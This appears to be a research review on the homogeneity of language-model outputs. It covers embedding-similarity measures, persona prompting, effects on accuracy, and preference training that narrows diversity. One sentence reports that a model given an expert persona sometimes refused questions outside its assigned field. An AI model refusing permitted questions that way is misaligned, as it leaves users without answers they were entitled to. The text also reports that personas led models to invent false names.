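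Answers about time were also unusually repetitive. In the exercise with one idea per answer, the most common idea accounted for 68% of answers about time, compared with 72% for change and only 23% for nature. The effective number of ideas ranged from 1.57 for change to 4.90 for nature.

Time was the least diverse of the 12 topics by mean cosine within a model, but the second most diverse by effective rank. The few answers that didn't use the river metaphor varied in many different directions, and effective rank counts those directions regardless of how rare they were.

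The rare images matter in practice because a model that occasionally produces an alternative may produce it more often when the prompt changes. Schaeffer and colleagues went on to test this.

### What a similarity of 0.8 means

Jiang and colleagues' baseline pairs answers to different queries. A pair might be a blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph on what would happen if the air had twice as much oxygen. A cosine similarity of 0.8 is extremely high by that standard, but any two writers who stayed on the same topic would easily exceed the baseline.

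A more demanding comparison uses pairs of answers to the same query that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. To identify these pairs in the original study's answers, Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 sort the answers to 15 queries by idea and used software to group the answers to 50 queries by their embeddings.

| Pairs of answers | Median cosine | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
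|---|---|---|---|
| Different queries | 0.11 | – | 0.05% |
| Same query, different ideas (sorted by Claude) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same query, different groups (sorted by embedding) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same query, any ideas (Jiang and colleagues, with min-p) | – | 81% | 61% |

Much of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues measured therefore comes from answering the same query in the same language at a similar length. Two answers with different ideas can still pass the 0.8 threshold. But same-query pairs overall pass it two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some of the similarity is real repetition.

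"Two to three times" is a rough estimate. The 61% comes from min-p sampling, although Schaeffer and colleagues note that the figure for ordinary sampling is at least as high. Jiang and colleagues describe the 61% as a share of pairs, but their chart seems to show averages for each query, which would make the two sets of percentages hard to compare.

The groupings add further uncertainty. Grouping by embedding is partly circular, since the same embeddings then supply the similarity scores. Sorting too finely would also raise the baseline, because two versions of one idea would count as different ideas. The two methods produced nearly the same median, which is reassuring.

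A single similarity threshold is unlikely to suit every query, because with grouping by embedding, the typical similarity between different ideas ranged from 0.26 for one query to 0.90 for another. Cosine similarity is also a modest guide to whether two answers share an idea. A pair that shares an idea has a higher cosine than a pair that doesn't about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

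The finding that the 50 most similar answers came from eight models has a comparable problem. If the models were completely interchangeable, 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 of the 25, so eight is closer to complete separation (one model) than to complete mixing. Schaeffer and colleagues offer 22 only as a rough guide, because the most similar answers are not a random draw.

Jiang and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply. In an October 2026 version of their paper, they are more cautious on both points. They describe the two groups of time metaphors as regions that stand out visually, and they acknowledge that answers to different queries are not a matched baseline.

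*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) still uses the original method, applying mean pairwise cosine to the same 100 queries to compare stages of post-training. Comparing two versions of one model on the same queries avoids much of the problem, because any similarity due to the query affects both versions.

### Similar content, different openings

A better threshold would not help if embedding similarity did not reflect what readers notice. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had eight people rate 90 pairs of answers from Jiang and colleagues' dataset, with three ratings per pair. They calculated rank correlations, where 1 means two measures put the pairs in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

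Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with people's ratings of similarity in meaning. Matching the answers sentence by sentence with the same embedding model raised the correlation to 0.61. For ratings of similarity in form (how the answers were written and laid out), the correlation with embedding similarity was only 0.14, which was not statistically significant. One pair had a cosine similarity of 0.85, but people rated its overall similarity 2 out of 5. Qiu and colleagues had edited some of the pairs to vary their form, so differences in form may be more common in this sample than in ordinary output.

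They then compared 18 models on 279 queries, with 30 answers from each model to each query. Each of their 25 measures gives a distance between two answers, and they converted the average distances into a common scale:

N = (random − between) / (random − within)

"Within" is the distance between one model's answers to the same query, "between" is the distance between different models' answers to the same query, and "random" is the distance between answers drawn at random from all queries and models. An N of 1 means that two models' answers to a query differ no more than one model's own answers do, and an N of 0 means that they differ as much as random answers. For embeddings, the distances were 0.101 within, 0.176 between and 0.895 at random, so N = (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101) = 0.91.

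Other measures separated the models much more clearly. N was 0.34 for BLEU, which measures shared words and phrases, 0.12 for the type of opening and 0.10 for the type of closing. Different models thus tend to cover similar content, but by default each starts and finishes its replies in its own way.

Qiu and colleagues also compared one release per year from 2024 to 2026 in each of five open-model families. A model's own answers became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly within models, but different models' answers became less alike on 14 of the 21 that changed significantly between models. Embeddings did not capture all of these changes. Between models, embedding distance fell by 10%, while the distance from sentence-by-sentence matching rose by 9.6%.

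Model sizes within the five families changed from year to year, so the cause of the trend is unclear. Most of the 18 models were also small, and the largest current models may behave differently.

Jiang and colleagues claim that individual models give repetitive answers and that different models' answers are becoming alike. The first claim is better supported. Schaeffer and colleagues reproduced the original measurement on their own set of models, most of them newer, and found a mean cosine similarity of 0.805 between answers from the same model. The second claim depends much more on the choice of measure.

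### The missing comparison with people

Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Schaeffer and colleagues compared models with people answering the same queries. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the models' answers are more alike than people's would be.

The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, going back at least to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus. If 80% of people also chose it, the models would be reproducing a human habit, whereas if only 20% did, they would be greatly exaggerating one, but the similarity scores among the models' answers would be the same either way. Even identical answers may simply reflect a human habit, since most people asked to complete "as busy as a" would probably write "bee".

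Some of the 100 queries leave little room for originality, so different people's answers to them would also be alike. *Reach Into The CHOIR* (2026) classifies the queries by how open-ended they are and rates several as low, including requests for a 30-word essay on global warming and a short summary about the Nissan R390, a racing car.

Researchers would have to decide which people to compare with a model. One person asked for fifty metaphors would remember earlier answers and avoid repeating them, whereas a model in fifty separate conversations starts afresh each time. Jiang and colleagues worry mainly that many people will receive similar text from the same few models. To study that concern, researchers should compare fifty answers from a model with one answer each from fifty people.

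Human comparisons do exist for other tasks, and they suggest that people vary more:

- According to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), Wenger and Kenett found that models' answers to standard creativity tests were substantially more alike than people's.
- Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson's comparison with real members of identity groups points the same way, but their models had a persona, so the result may not apply to the default voice.
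- Shaib and colleagues reanalysed stories that people had written either alone or with help from a model. The compression ratio was 2.90 for people writing alone and 3.06 for those helped by a model that had been tuned to follow instructions. Length can't explain the difference, as the stories averaged 375 and 370 words.

None of these results shows how varied people's answers to the 100 queries would be. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, paying crowdworkers to answer three prompts. They suspected that language models had written most of the answers, so they did not use those answers as a baseline. A larger study would need a way to verify that people wrote their own answers, such as supervised writing sessions.

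## Do personas widen the range of answers?

Without a persona, the models occasionally described time as a thief, a weaver or a sculptor. A persona could make these images more common, or it could replace the river with another image that is repeated just as often. In the second case, only a set of personas that produce different images would widen the range.

### One persona and many

Suppose a question has three possible answers, each expressing a different idea. The shares below are invented. The entropy of a set of shares p is H = −Σ p ln p, and exp(H) is the effective number of ideas.

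| Source of the answers | Shares of the three ideas | Entropy | Effective ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.898 | 2.45 |
| Persona A | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.639 | 1.89 |
| Persona B | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.639 | 1.89 |
| A and B, half each | 0.45, 0.45, 0.1 | 0.949 | 2.58 |

Either persona alone narrows the range, but the two together widen it slightly. The entropy of the pool splits into two parts, much as the spread of embeddings does:

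entropy of the pool = average entropy within a persona + information the persona carries about the idea

The second part, mutual information, measures how much easier it is to predict an answer's idea once you know its persona. The two parts add up to the pool's entropy because −ln q = −ln p + ln(p/q) for every answer, where p is the share of the answer's idea within its persona and q is the idea's share in the pool. Averaging each term over all the answers gives the pool's entropy, the average entropy within a persona and the mutual information, in that order.

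For persona A, the information term is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) = 0.310. By symmetry, persona B has the same value. Adding this term to 0.639 gives 0.949. When the parts are expressed as effective numbers, they multiply instead of adding, so the total is 1.89 × 1.36 = 2.58.

With k equally common personas, the information can't exceed ln k, so two personas can at most double the effective number of ideas, and only if they have no ideas in common. A thousand personas that all favour the same idea to the same degree carry no information.

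Adding a persona can reduce variety. If a third persona has the same shares as A, the effective number for the pool falls from 2.58 to 2.51, because A's favourite becomes more common. If the third persona prefers the third idea, with shares of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the number rises to 3. The choice of personas therefore matters as well as their number. In *Breaking Homogeneity*, Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) nearly doubled the separation between personas' answers by generating personas to be unlike one another instead of picking them at random.

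Measuring the variety within each persona separately from the variety between personas requires several answers per persona. Data generators often collect only one, so the entropy within each persona appears to be zero and all the variety appears to come from the personas, even if they have no effect. The safest check is to collect the same total number of answers with no persona and compare the two pools.

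### Personas against a word limit

Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting*, tested whether personas make the wording of answers less repetitive. They used 100 creative prompts and 100 personas, with a detailed and a coarse version of each persona. For example, "a PR manager with insights into public relations strategy and press releases for influencers" became "a PR manager". The main models were DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 70B. The persona and the question went into a single prompt that began "Assume you are the following persona", so the study did not test personas in a separate system prompt.

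Some versions of the prompt, with and without a persona, also limit the number of words. This control is useful because an answer's length distorts measures of its wording.

For DeepSeek-V3, personas reduced grammatical repetition, measured as the compression ratio of the texts' parts of speech. The ratio was 5.50 with no persona and 4.90 with a hundred detailed personas. A word limit with no persona lowered it nearly as much, to 4.95.

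The results for Llama 8B, one of two smaller models in the study, show how much depends on the measure:

| Condition | Grammatical repetition | Repeated four-word runs | N-gram diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 5.78 | 1.59 | 2.86 |
| Coarse persona | 5.42 | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| Detailed persona | 5.36 | 2.04 | 2.90 |
| No persona, word limit | 5.24 | 0.50 | 3.13 |
| Coarse persona, word limit | 5.10 | 0.70 | 3.10 |
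| Detailed persona, word limit | 5.06 | 0.77 | 3.09 |

Lower values in the first two columns of numbers mean more variety, as do higher values in the third. Personas reduced grammatical repetition with or without the word limit, but they increased the repetition of four-word runs. This may be because a persona can add the same stock opening, such as "As a PR manager", to every answer. With the word limit, personas also slightly lowered n-gram diversity. Detailed and coarse personas hardly differed on any measure.

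A separate measure of how similar the answers were in meaning barely changed for this model. It was 0.57 with no persona, 0.57 with detailed personas and 0.56 with coarse ones.

Crossing 100 prompts with 100 personas gives 10,000 answers for each type of persona, but one no-persona answer per prompt gives only 100. Compression ratios for sets of such different sizes would not be comparable. The persona scores are averages with standard deviations, which suggests that Kambhatla and colleagues scored smaller sets, probably one persona's answers to all 100 prompts at a time. If so, the scores measure how repetitive each persona's answers are across topics, but not whether different personas would answer the same question differently, which the information term measures.

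The published examples include the question "What are the best day trips near San Francisco?" With no persona, DeepSeek-V3 listed seven options, including Napa Valley, Muir Woods and Half Moon Bay. As a PR manager for influencers, it kept Napa and Muir Woods but added Big Sur, Monterey, Carmel and Sausalito, recommending them for travel vlogs. As a PR manager with no mention of influencers, it added only Sausalito. The detail about influencers did change the content in this case, but there was only one answer per condition, so some of the difference could be chance.

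The personas changed the voice of Llama 70B's answers but not the destination. In all three conditions, it mistakenly recommended Palm Springs, which is hundreds of miles from San Francisco. As the PR manager with influencer clients, it wrote of "the pleasure of coordinating luxurious getaways" there, and as the plain PR manager, it wrote that it was "thrilled to share the best of Palm Springs".

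According to the final version of the paper, from November 2025, personas increase lexical diversity, especially in larger models, but adding detail to them brings minimal gains compared with a length cutoff. That is a fair reading of the results if "lexical diversity" refers only to variety in wording, not in ideas.

Personas also made the lengths of the answers more uniform, but this isn't inevitable. *Generating Diverse Personas for User Simulators to Test Interview Dialogue Systems* (2026) describes simulated users in interviews about travel and about sweets. When the personas differed in how elaborately they spoke, the standard deviation of utterance length rose from 7.0 to 18.2 in the travel interviews and from 8.0 to 17.7 in the interviews about sweets. Describing a persona as talkative or terse gives a model a reason to write more or less, which a job title mostly doesn't.

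### The poet who avoids clichés

Schaeffer and colleagues tested a single persona on the metaphor task, where ideas are easier to count. They put the role and the request in one prompt, which began "You are a poet known for startling, unexpected imagery that avoids clichés" and then asked for a metaphor. They used the same 15 models and 12 topics as before, and compared the answers with the persona to those without it.

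| Measure, averaged over topics | Bare request | Poet |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank within one model | 17.4 | 28.9 |
| Effective rank of all models pooled | 43.7 | 120.2 |
| Spread of all models pooled | 0.341 | 0.443 |
| Share of answers expressing the most common idea | 39% | 18% |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.99 |

The pooled answers became almost three times as diverse, as measured by effective rank. Their spread rose by only 30%, so they varied in more directions but weren't much further apart. The poet's answers were also about a quarter shorter than the default ones, so longer texts can't explain the increase in diversity.

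The increase in the effective number of ideas was not statistically significant, but the counting method could have missed new ideas, so the poet may have done more than reword the same few. Claude Fable 5 sorted 100 answers per topic and prompt, and an idea counted only if at least ten of the 100 answers expressed it. If ten answers compared time to a river and the other 90 each used a unique image, only the river would count, and the effective number of ideas would be 1.

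The labeller could not match 20% of the default answers to any of the counted ideas. This share rose to between 39% and 45% for the poet prompt and one other reworded prompt. The extra unmatched answers could be new metaphors or odd variations that don't amount to an idea, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish between the two.

The fall in the most common idea's share is better evidence of a real change in content. Some of the fall follows automatically from the larger number of unplaced answers, but the share also fell from 48% to 34% among the answers the labeller could place. The poet persona's answers evidently used the standard image less often, whatever took its place.

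The poet prompt also asked for startling imagery and no clichés, so it is unclear how much of this effect came from the persona. Schaeffer and colleagues tried four other rewordings, none of which assigned a role, and all of them raised effective rank. One told the model to consider what metaphor most language models would produce and then choose a different approach. Its effective number of ideas was 3.97, almost the same as the poet's 3.99, and its most common idea accounted for 20% of answers, compared with 18% for the poet.

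Another rewording asked for "an original, memorable metaphor" that avoids clichés. It increased the effective rank of the differences between models by 25.7%, compared with 25.9% for the poet prompt. The poet prompt had the highest effective rank within individual models and in the pool, so the role may have some effect of its own. Isolating that effect would take two more prompts, one that says only "You are a poet" and one that asks for startling, unexpected imagery without mentioning a poet.

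Where such a request is placed might also matter. Schaeffer and colleagues cite NoveltyBench, a 2025 benchmark of models' diversity, in which a system prompt asking for novelty had only a marginal effect. But that test counted distinct answers instead of measuring embeddings, as theirs did, so the two differed in more than placement.

The poet experiment also can't show what a bank of personas would do, because it used only one persona and its pool consisted of different models. In the entropy formula, the gain comes from the variety within a persona.

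### Random personas and other languages

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared very small sets of personas in *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity*. For each question, they pooled three answers from a model. In the random-persona method, the answers came from personas with different professions and personality traits. In the multilingual method, they came from English, Chinese and Japanese versions of the prompt.

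The multilingual prompts also contained a persona. The basic version was "You are a Chinese-speaking assistant" or the equivalent, in the relevant language, and the enhanced version added a name, a birthplace and a favourite food. The researchers also tried the same personas entirely in English, which they called multicultural prompting. In both kinds of prompt, they added the persona to the query itself. The baseline was three paraphrases of the question put to a helpful assistant.

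One task used statements about social norms that between 25% and 75% of annotators agreed with, such as "It's wrong to keep your health a secret". The model chose one of four options, two agreeing and two disagreeing, each with a different reason. The table gives the average entropy of the three choices as a fraction of the maximum for four options.

| Method | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 70B | Llama 8B |
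|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.079 | 0.089 | 0.050 | 0.094 |
| Higher temperature | 0.161 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.236 |
| Random personas | 0.166 | 0.128 | 0.135 | 0.143 |
| Basic cultural persona, in English | 0.191 | 0.127 | 0.105 | 0.257 |
| Basic cultural persona, three languages | 0.249 | 0.299 | 0.262 | 0.555 |
| Enhanced cultural persona, in English | 0.280 | 0.167 | 0.280 | 0.164 |
| Enhanced cultural persona, three languages | 0.300 | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.471 |

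Random personas beat the baseline for every model, but the effect is smaller than "twice the entropy" might suggest. When two of three choices match and the third differs, the normalised entropy is 0.46. GPT-4o's average was 0.166, so its three personas gave differing answers on at most 36% of the questions. On the rest, all three chose the same option for the same reason. Answers differed on at most 17% of questions with the baseline and at most 65% with the enhanced multilingual prompts. For GPT-4o, raising the temperature to 1.3 did almost as well as random personas.

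The comparison is somewhat unfair to personas in general, because Wang and colleagues deliberately kept cultural information out of the random ones and then tested them on questions where culture is likely to matter. A plumber and a cheerful accountant, for example, may have no reason to disagree about family reunions. The enhanced personas in English came close to the multilingual prompts for GPT-4o and Llama 70B. A persona carries information about an answer only if the model associates the persona's details with that answer.

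For GPT-4o mini, however, the language mattered far more than the persona. The enhanced personas scored 0.167 in English and 0.304 in three languages. This broadly matches Won and Hu's finding that a native-speaker persona and writing in the language are not interchangeable. The two studies' results differ on the effect of language alone. In preliminary tests, Wang and colleagues found that it did not increase diversity without a persona, but in Won and Hu's advice experiment, asking the question in another language was enough to change the models' choice of action. Different tasks and models could explain the difference.

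High entropy doesn't always mean a wide range of views. A model that picked among the four options at random would have an average entropy of 0.56, and Llama 8B scored 0.555 with the basic multilingual prompts. Its entropy for agreeing or disagreeing was 0.465, well below the 0.69 that random choices would give, so it wasn't merely guessing. Still, a small model that is unreliable in Japanese would look more diverse by this measure than one that understood the question equally well in every language.

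In the other task, the model named ten people in a profession for each of 105 questions, such as "Name some writers that inspire you". GPT-4o mini labelled the people's nationality, ethnicity and region, and the score was the average normalised entropy. Random personas raised the score only slightly, from 0.315 to 0.335 for GPT-4o and from 0.311 to 0.312 for Llama 70B. For GPT-4o, adding "Please try to be as diverse as possible" raised it more, to 0.370, and the basic multilingual prompts raised it to 0.415.

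Some of the added names were false. Human annotators searched for 105 Chinese names from each method to see whether a person of that name worked in the profession. With the basic persona, they couldn't confirm 28 names when the prompt was in English and 13 when it was in Chinese. With the enhanced persona, the figures were 20 and 8. An invented name raises the entropy of a list as much as a real one, so a persona can appear to widen a model's knowledge when it has only led the model to invent more names.

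These were older models, and three answers are too few to show what a large persona bank could do. Entropy did increase when Wang and colleagues went from three languages to five.

### Asking for several answers at once

With personas and translations, the model still answers each request without access to its other answers. Wang and colleagues tested step-by-step recall, which instead puts the earlier answers into the next prompt and asks for new ones. On the task of naming people, this method scored higher than random personas for all four models (0.378 against 0.335 for GPT-4o, with similar gaps for the others).

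Verbalized sampling asks the model for several answers in a single reply, along with the probability of each. The software then draws one answer or keeps the whole list. Schaeffer and colleagues cite *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that prompts can raise measured diversity, but they did not test the method themselves.

Suppose a model compares time to a river in 85% of separate conversations. When asked for five metaphors with probabilities, it lists river at 0.4, thief at 0.2, weaver at 0.2, sculptor at 0.1 and candle at 0.1. Drawing from this list with those probabilities gives an effective number of 4.4 ideas, and weighting all five equally gives 5.

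The gain depends on the stated probabilities differing from how often the model usually gives each answer. If the list gave the river its true 85%, sampling from the list by those probabilities would return the river as often as before. A user who wants variety can avoid this by ignoring the probabilities or by asking only for low-probability answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues' default answers contain some evidence that lists bring out rarer ideas. In the 132 answers about time that listed several metaphors, the river came first 45 times but made up only 34 of the 480 later items. Of the 37 different metaphors in the whole collection, 26 appeared only in lists. Only a few models wrote lists, so some of this may be a difference between models. Later items are also bound to differ from the first, since models don't repeat a metaphor within a list.

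Variety within one list doesn't guarantee variety across lists, because a hundred users who each ask for five metaphors could all receive the same five. Personas might help if they led the model to write different lists. None of the experiments by Kambhatla, Schaeffer, Wang and their colleagues compared random personas with verbalized sampling or combined the two. A fair comparison would give each method the same number of final answers, because one request for a list of five yields as many ideas as five persona prompts that each ask for one.

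## What do personas do to quality, and must diversity cost quality?

A wider range of answers is useful only if the answers are still good. "Good" means correct when a question has one right answer, but for a metaphor or an evening's plans, it means that people rate the answer as useful and well written, or that a model trained to predict their ratings scores it highly. Most early research on personas and quality is about correctness, which is much easier to score.

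### Expert personas on questions with one right answer

One of the oldest pieces of prompting advice is to tell the model that it is a lawyer or a mathematician. Zheng and colleagues tested 162 roles on 2,410 multiple-choice questions in 26 subjects. Of the roles, 112 were occupations, and most of the rest were relationships such as "mother" or "friend". No role significantly raised accuracy compared with using no role. Most had no significant effect, and a few lowered accuracy. Roles that matched the subject did only slightly better than roles that didn't.

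Using the best of the 162 roles for each question would have raised accuracy significantly, but the researchers' automatic methods for choosing a role often did no better than picking one at random. Much of the potential gain from using the best role is probably due to chance, because even if every role led to a random guess, at least one of 162 guesses at a four-option question would almost certainly be right.

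Luz de Araujo and Roth found much larger differences, but mainly because some personas made answers worse. On a test of common misconceptions, GPT-3.5 was 38.56 percentage points more accurate as an "asexual person" than as a "person with fascism ideology". Averaged over three question sets, the gap between the best and worst personas was 20.77 points for GPT-3.5 and 4.58 for GPT-4.

They also ranked the personas, along with a no-persona baseline, by accuracy on MMLU, the test that Zheng and colleagues used. Averaged across the seven models, the baseline ranked first on the test as a whole. On psychology questions, "psychologist" ranked first and the baseline third. On health questions, the baseline ranked first, and the 11 healthcare personas had an average rank of about 59. An expert persona could therefore help within its own specialty, but not reliably.

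### Names, favourite colours and toddlers

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) argued that an expert persona should never lower accuracy and that an irrelevant detail in a persona should have no effect. They tested nine open models on 27 tasks with a total of 21,575 questions about facts, reasoning and mathematics. They do not specify in the main text whether they put the persona in the system prompt or the user's message.

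Some expert personas stayed the same for a whole task, such as "expert in biology". A model wrote others for each question at three levels of specialisation, for example history, ancient history and Minoan civilization. Depending on the model and the type of expert, accuracy either rose or did not change significantly in 78% to 100% of tasks. Results were best with Llama 3.1 70B, where experts at the middle level raised accuracy in 37% of tasks and lowered it in none. With Gemma 2 27B, the most specialised experts lowered accuracy in 22% of tasks and raised it in 11%.

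The irrelevant details were statements such as "Your name is Gustavo" and "Your favorite color is green". For each task, the researchers took the worst result among 12 names and the worst among six colours. This result differed significantly from the result with no persona, usually for the worse, in 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of detail. The largest drop was almost 30 percentage points.

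Choosing the worst of 12 results exaggerates the problem, because one of them is likely to be low by chance. But a separate regression on all the names and colours also found a significant average loss of accuracy, so selection can't explain the whole effect. In similar regressions, relevant details made little difference. Accuracy rose by 0.8 points for each step in specialisation, 0.7 for each level of education and 0.2 for each step closer to the task's subject.

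A persona bank adds many such details to its prompts, so a data generator that writes worked mathematical solutions in character may introduce errors along with the variety. One precaution would be to use the persona to write the problem but not the solution.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tried to make the models less sensitive to irrelevant details. In one method, they added an instruction to the prompt that such details should not affect the quality of the answer. In another, the model answered without a persona and then revised its answer in character. Both methods helped the two largest models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, but made smaller ones less accurate. Revising an existing answer also limited how far the persona could change it, which would be a drawback when personas are used to increase diversity.

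*Stop Telling AI Who to Be* summarises a Wharton School experiment that tested both expert and low-knowledge personas. Six models answered hundreds of graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law, 25 times for each prompt. Expert personas usually made no difference to accuracy, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the main exception. Assigning expertise in the wrong field sometimes lowered accuracy, and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes refused to answer because the question was outside its assigned field. "You are a toddler" lowered accuracy in most models, while the effect of a layperson persona varied. The summary gives no scores, so the size of these effects is unclear.

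The toddler result is arguably good role-play, since a toddler shouldn't be able to answer questions about quantum mechanics. It also suggests why personas lower accuracy more easily than they raise it. A model can leave out what it knows to fit a persona, but telling it that it is an expert doesn't give it new knowledge.

Wharton concludes that personas shape style and not substance, but its own example suggests that they shape substance too, because a compliance officer and a sales executive would point out different risks and opportunities. Those differences matter to the reader even though a multiple-choice test can't detect them.

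### Expert roles and open-ended advice

In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 open-ended questions on medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. It answered each question with no role, with a simple statement such as "You are an experienced cardiologist", and with a role prompt from a collection of 38. The collection's prompts went in the system prompt. Software chose among them either by embedding similarity alone or by having Gemini Flash pick from an embedding-based shortlist. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being shown which prompt had produced them.

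| Role | Accuracy | Depth of expertise | Clarity | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.69 |
| Simple expert statement | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.63 |
| Role prompt chosen by embedding | 3.99 | 3.90 | 4.51 | 4.78 |
| Role prompt chosen by Gemini Flash | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.81 |

Every kind of role increased depth and reduced clarity. The two effects nearly cancelled out in the overall average, which was 4.39 with no role and 4.38 with the role that Gemini Flash chose, so a reader who saw only the average would conclude that the role did almost nothing.

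Some of the lost clarity came from how Xiao and colleagues wrote their role prompts, which were meant to encourage professional terminology. The simple expert statement reduced clarity only about half as much as the prompts Gemini Flash chose, and it increased depth about two-thirds as much. Answers written with the 38 role prompts were also much longer, and an LLM judge may rate an answer as deeper because it is longer.

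The effect also depended on the type of question. When users needed advice, as with "I've been having chest pain for three days", the role Gemini Flash chose raised the overall score slightly, from 4.38 to 4.40. When they needed an explanation, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation, it lowered the score from 4.44 to 4.32. An expert's caution is useful to someone with chest pain, but it may only make an explanation of inflation harder to follow.

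The question about a free evening in Seoul is a request for advice, but travel was not one of the six fields. The models named in these accuracy and expert-role tests also all date from 2025 or earlier, though it is unclear which others Wharton used. Newer models may be less sensitive to an irrelevant name or colour.

### Why preference training narrows the range

Expert roles improve one kind of quality but worsen another. The conflict between quality and diversity begins earlier, in post-training. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer and gives each answer a score. Training then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

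For a given prompt, let p₀(y) be the probability of answer y before this training, p(y) its probability afterwards and r(y) its reward. The aim is to choose the probabilities p that maximise

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/p₀(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the probabilities haven't changed and positive otherwise. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

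Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026) start from the known solution to this problem in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*:

p*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why p* is the best choice, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r(y) = β ln(p*(y)/p₀(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this for r(y) in the original expression turns it into

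β ln Z − β Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/p*(y))

The first term doesn't depend on p. The sum is another Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it can't be negative, and it is zero only when p equals p*. The whole expression is therefore largest at p*.

Suppose a model compares time to a river with probability 0.6 and to a thief with probability 0.4, and the river's reward is higher by 1. If β is 0.5, training multiplies the river's share relative to the thief's by exp(1/0.5) = 7.39. The shares become 0.6 × 7.39 = 4.43 and 0.4, which rescale to probabilities of about 0.92 and 0.08. The effective number of ideas falls from 1.96 to 1.33.

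A smaller difference in reward can widen the range slightly. If the thief's reward is higher by 0.2, for example, the two shares become almost equal. If the rewards are the same, the shares stay at 0.6 and 0.4. Preference training therefore doesn't have to narrow the range, but it will whenever the reward model gives one of the common answers a clearly higher reward.

It can also happen when the preference is slight, if β is small enough. In one set of experiments, Pan and colleagues set β to 0.01 for standard preference training. At the exact optimum, which real training doesn't reach, a reward gap of 0.05 would then multiply the ratio of two answers' probabilities by exp(5), or about 148. Whether 0.05 is a slight preference depends on the scale of the rewards.

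A persona instruction is part of the prompt, so it changes both the starting probabilities and the rewards. With a native Korean speaker persona, for example, a Korean dish may get the highest reward as a dinner suggestion. The same multiplication applies, so each persona may have its own narrow set of likely answers.

### Combining a base model with its aligned version

Some researchers try to recover the lost variety directly from the base model. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) first measured how much had been lost by comparing the base version of Llama 3 8B with its aligned (post-trained) version. Each version wrote ten answers to each of a set of open-ended prompts, with no persona. Software grouped answers with the same meaning, and a separate reward model scored their quality.

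| Model | Distinct meanings in ten answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 8.13 | 1.28 |
| Aligned | 2.58 | 7.62 |

The base model was 3.15 times as diverse, and the aligned model scored 5.95 times as high on quality. The second ratio means little, because it depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. The base model's low reward suggests that many of its different answers were poor, so post-training did not remove five or six good answers per prompt.

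Wang and colleagues combined the two models by switching between them during generation. In their most successful version, the aligned model supplies punctuation and formatting. For other text, the base model supplies the next word if its most likely token has a probability below a chosen threshold, and the aligned model supplies it otherwise. For example, when someone asks for a summer destination in the United States, many place names could come next, so the base model is likely to choose the place. A higher threshold increases diversity because the base model writes more of the text.

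They compared the method with min-p sampling on the kind of queries that Jiang and colleagues had used to study repetition, with the threshold set to match quality. About 15% of the method's answer pairs had an embedding similarity below 0.6, compared with 8% for min-p. In a separate evaluation, four expert annotators judged the combined system's sets of answers more diverse than the aligned model's alone for 79% of prompts in one collection and 64% in another. They also rated its quality higher, at 4.04 against 2.83 out of 5 in the first collection and 3.83 against 3.44 in the second.

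The higher quality ratings are surprising because the reward model had scored the two systems almost equally, at 5.85 for the combined system and 5.93 for the aligned model. Either the reward model did not capture something that people noticed, or people preferred less formulaic answers. The annotators agreed well on quality but much less on diversity. The combined system tended to end its answers too early at settings that strongly favoured diversity.

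Switching randomly between the models made the wording more varied but added little variety in meaning. Switching between two aligned models barely helped. The gain evidently depends on using the base model where several continuations make sense.

A second method joins the two models permanently. In *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026) combined the lower layers of an aligned model with the upper layers of its base model, without further training. They tried every dividing point in versions of Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5 with about seven billion parameters. Nearly all the merged models gave answers more varied in meaning than the aligned model's. In most settings, merging also gave a better trade-off between diversity and quality than changing the temperature, and temperatures above 1 sharply reduced quality.

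Sumita and colleagues measured this trade-off only for translation and summarisation, where variety is least useful. The aligned Qwen model also scored lower than its base model on quality, probably because they gave every model plain text without the chat format that aligned models are trained on. The Llama results are therefore better evidence about the usual conflict between diversity and quality.

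### Keeping quality fixed and maximising diversity

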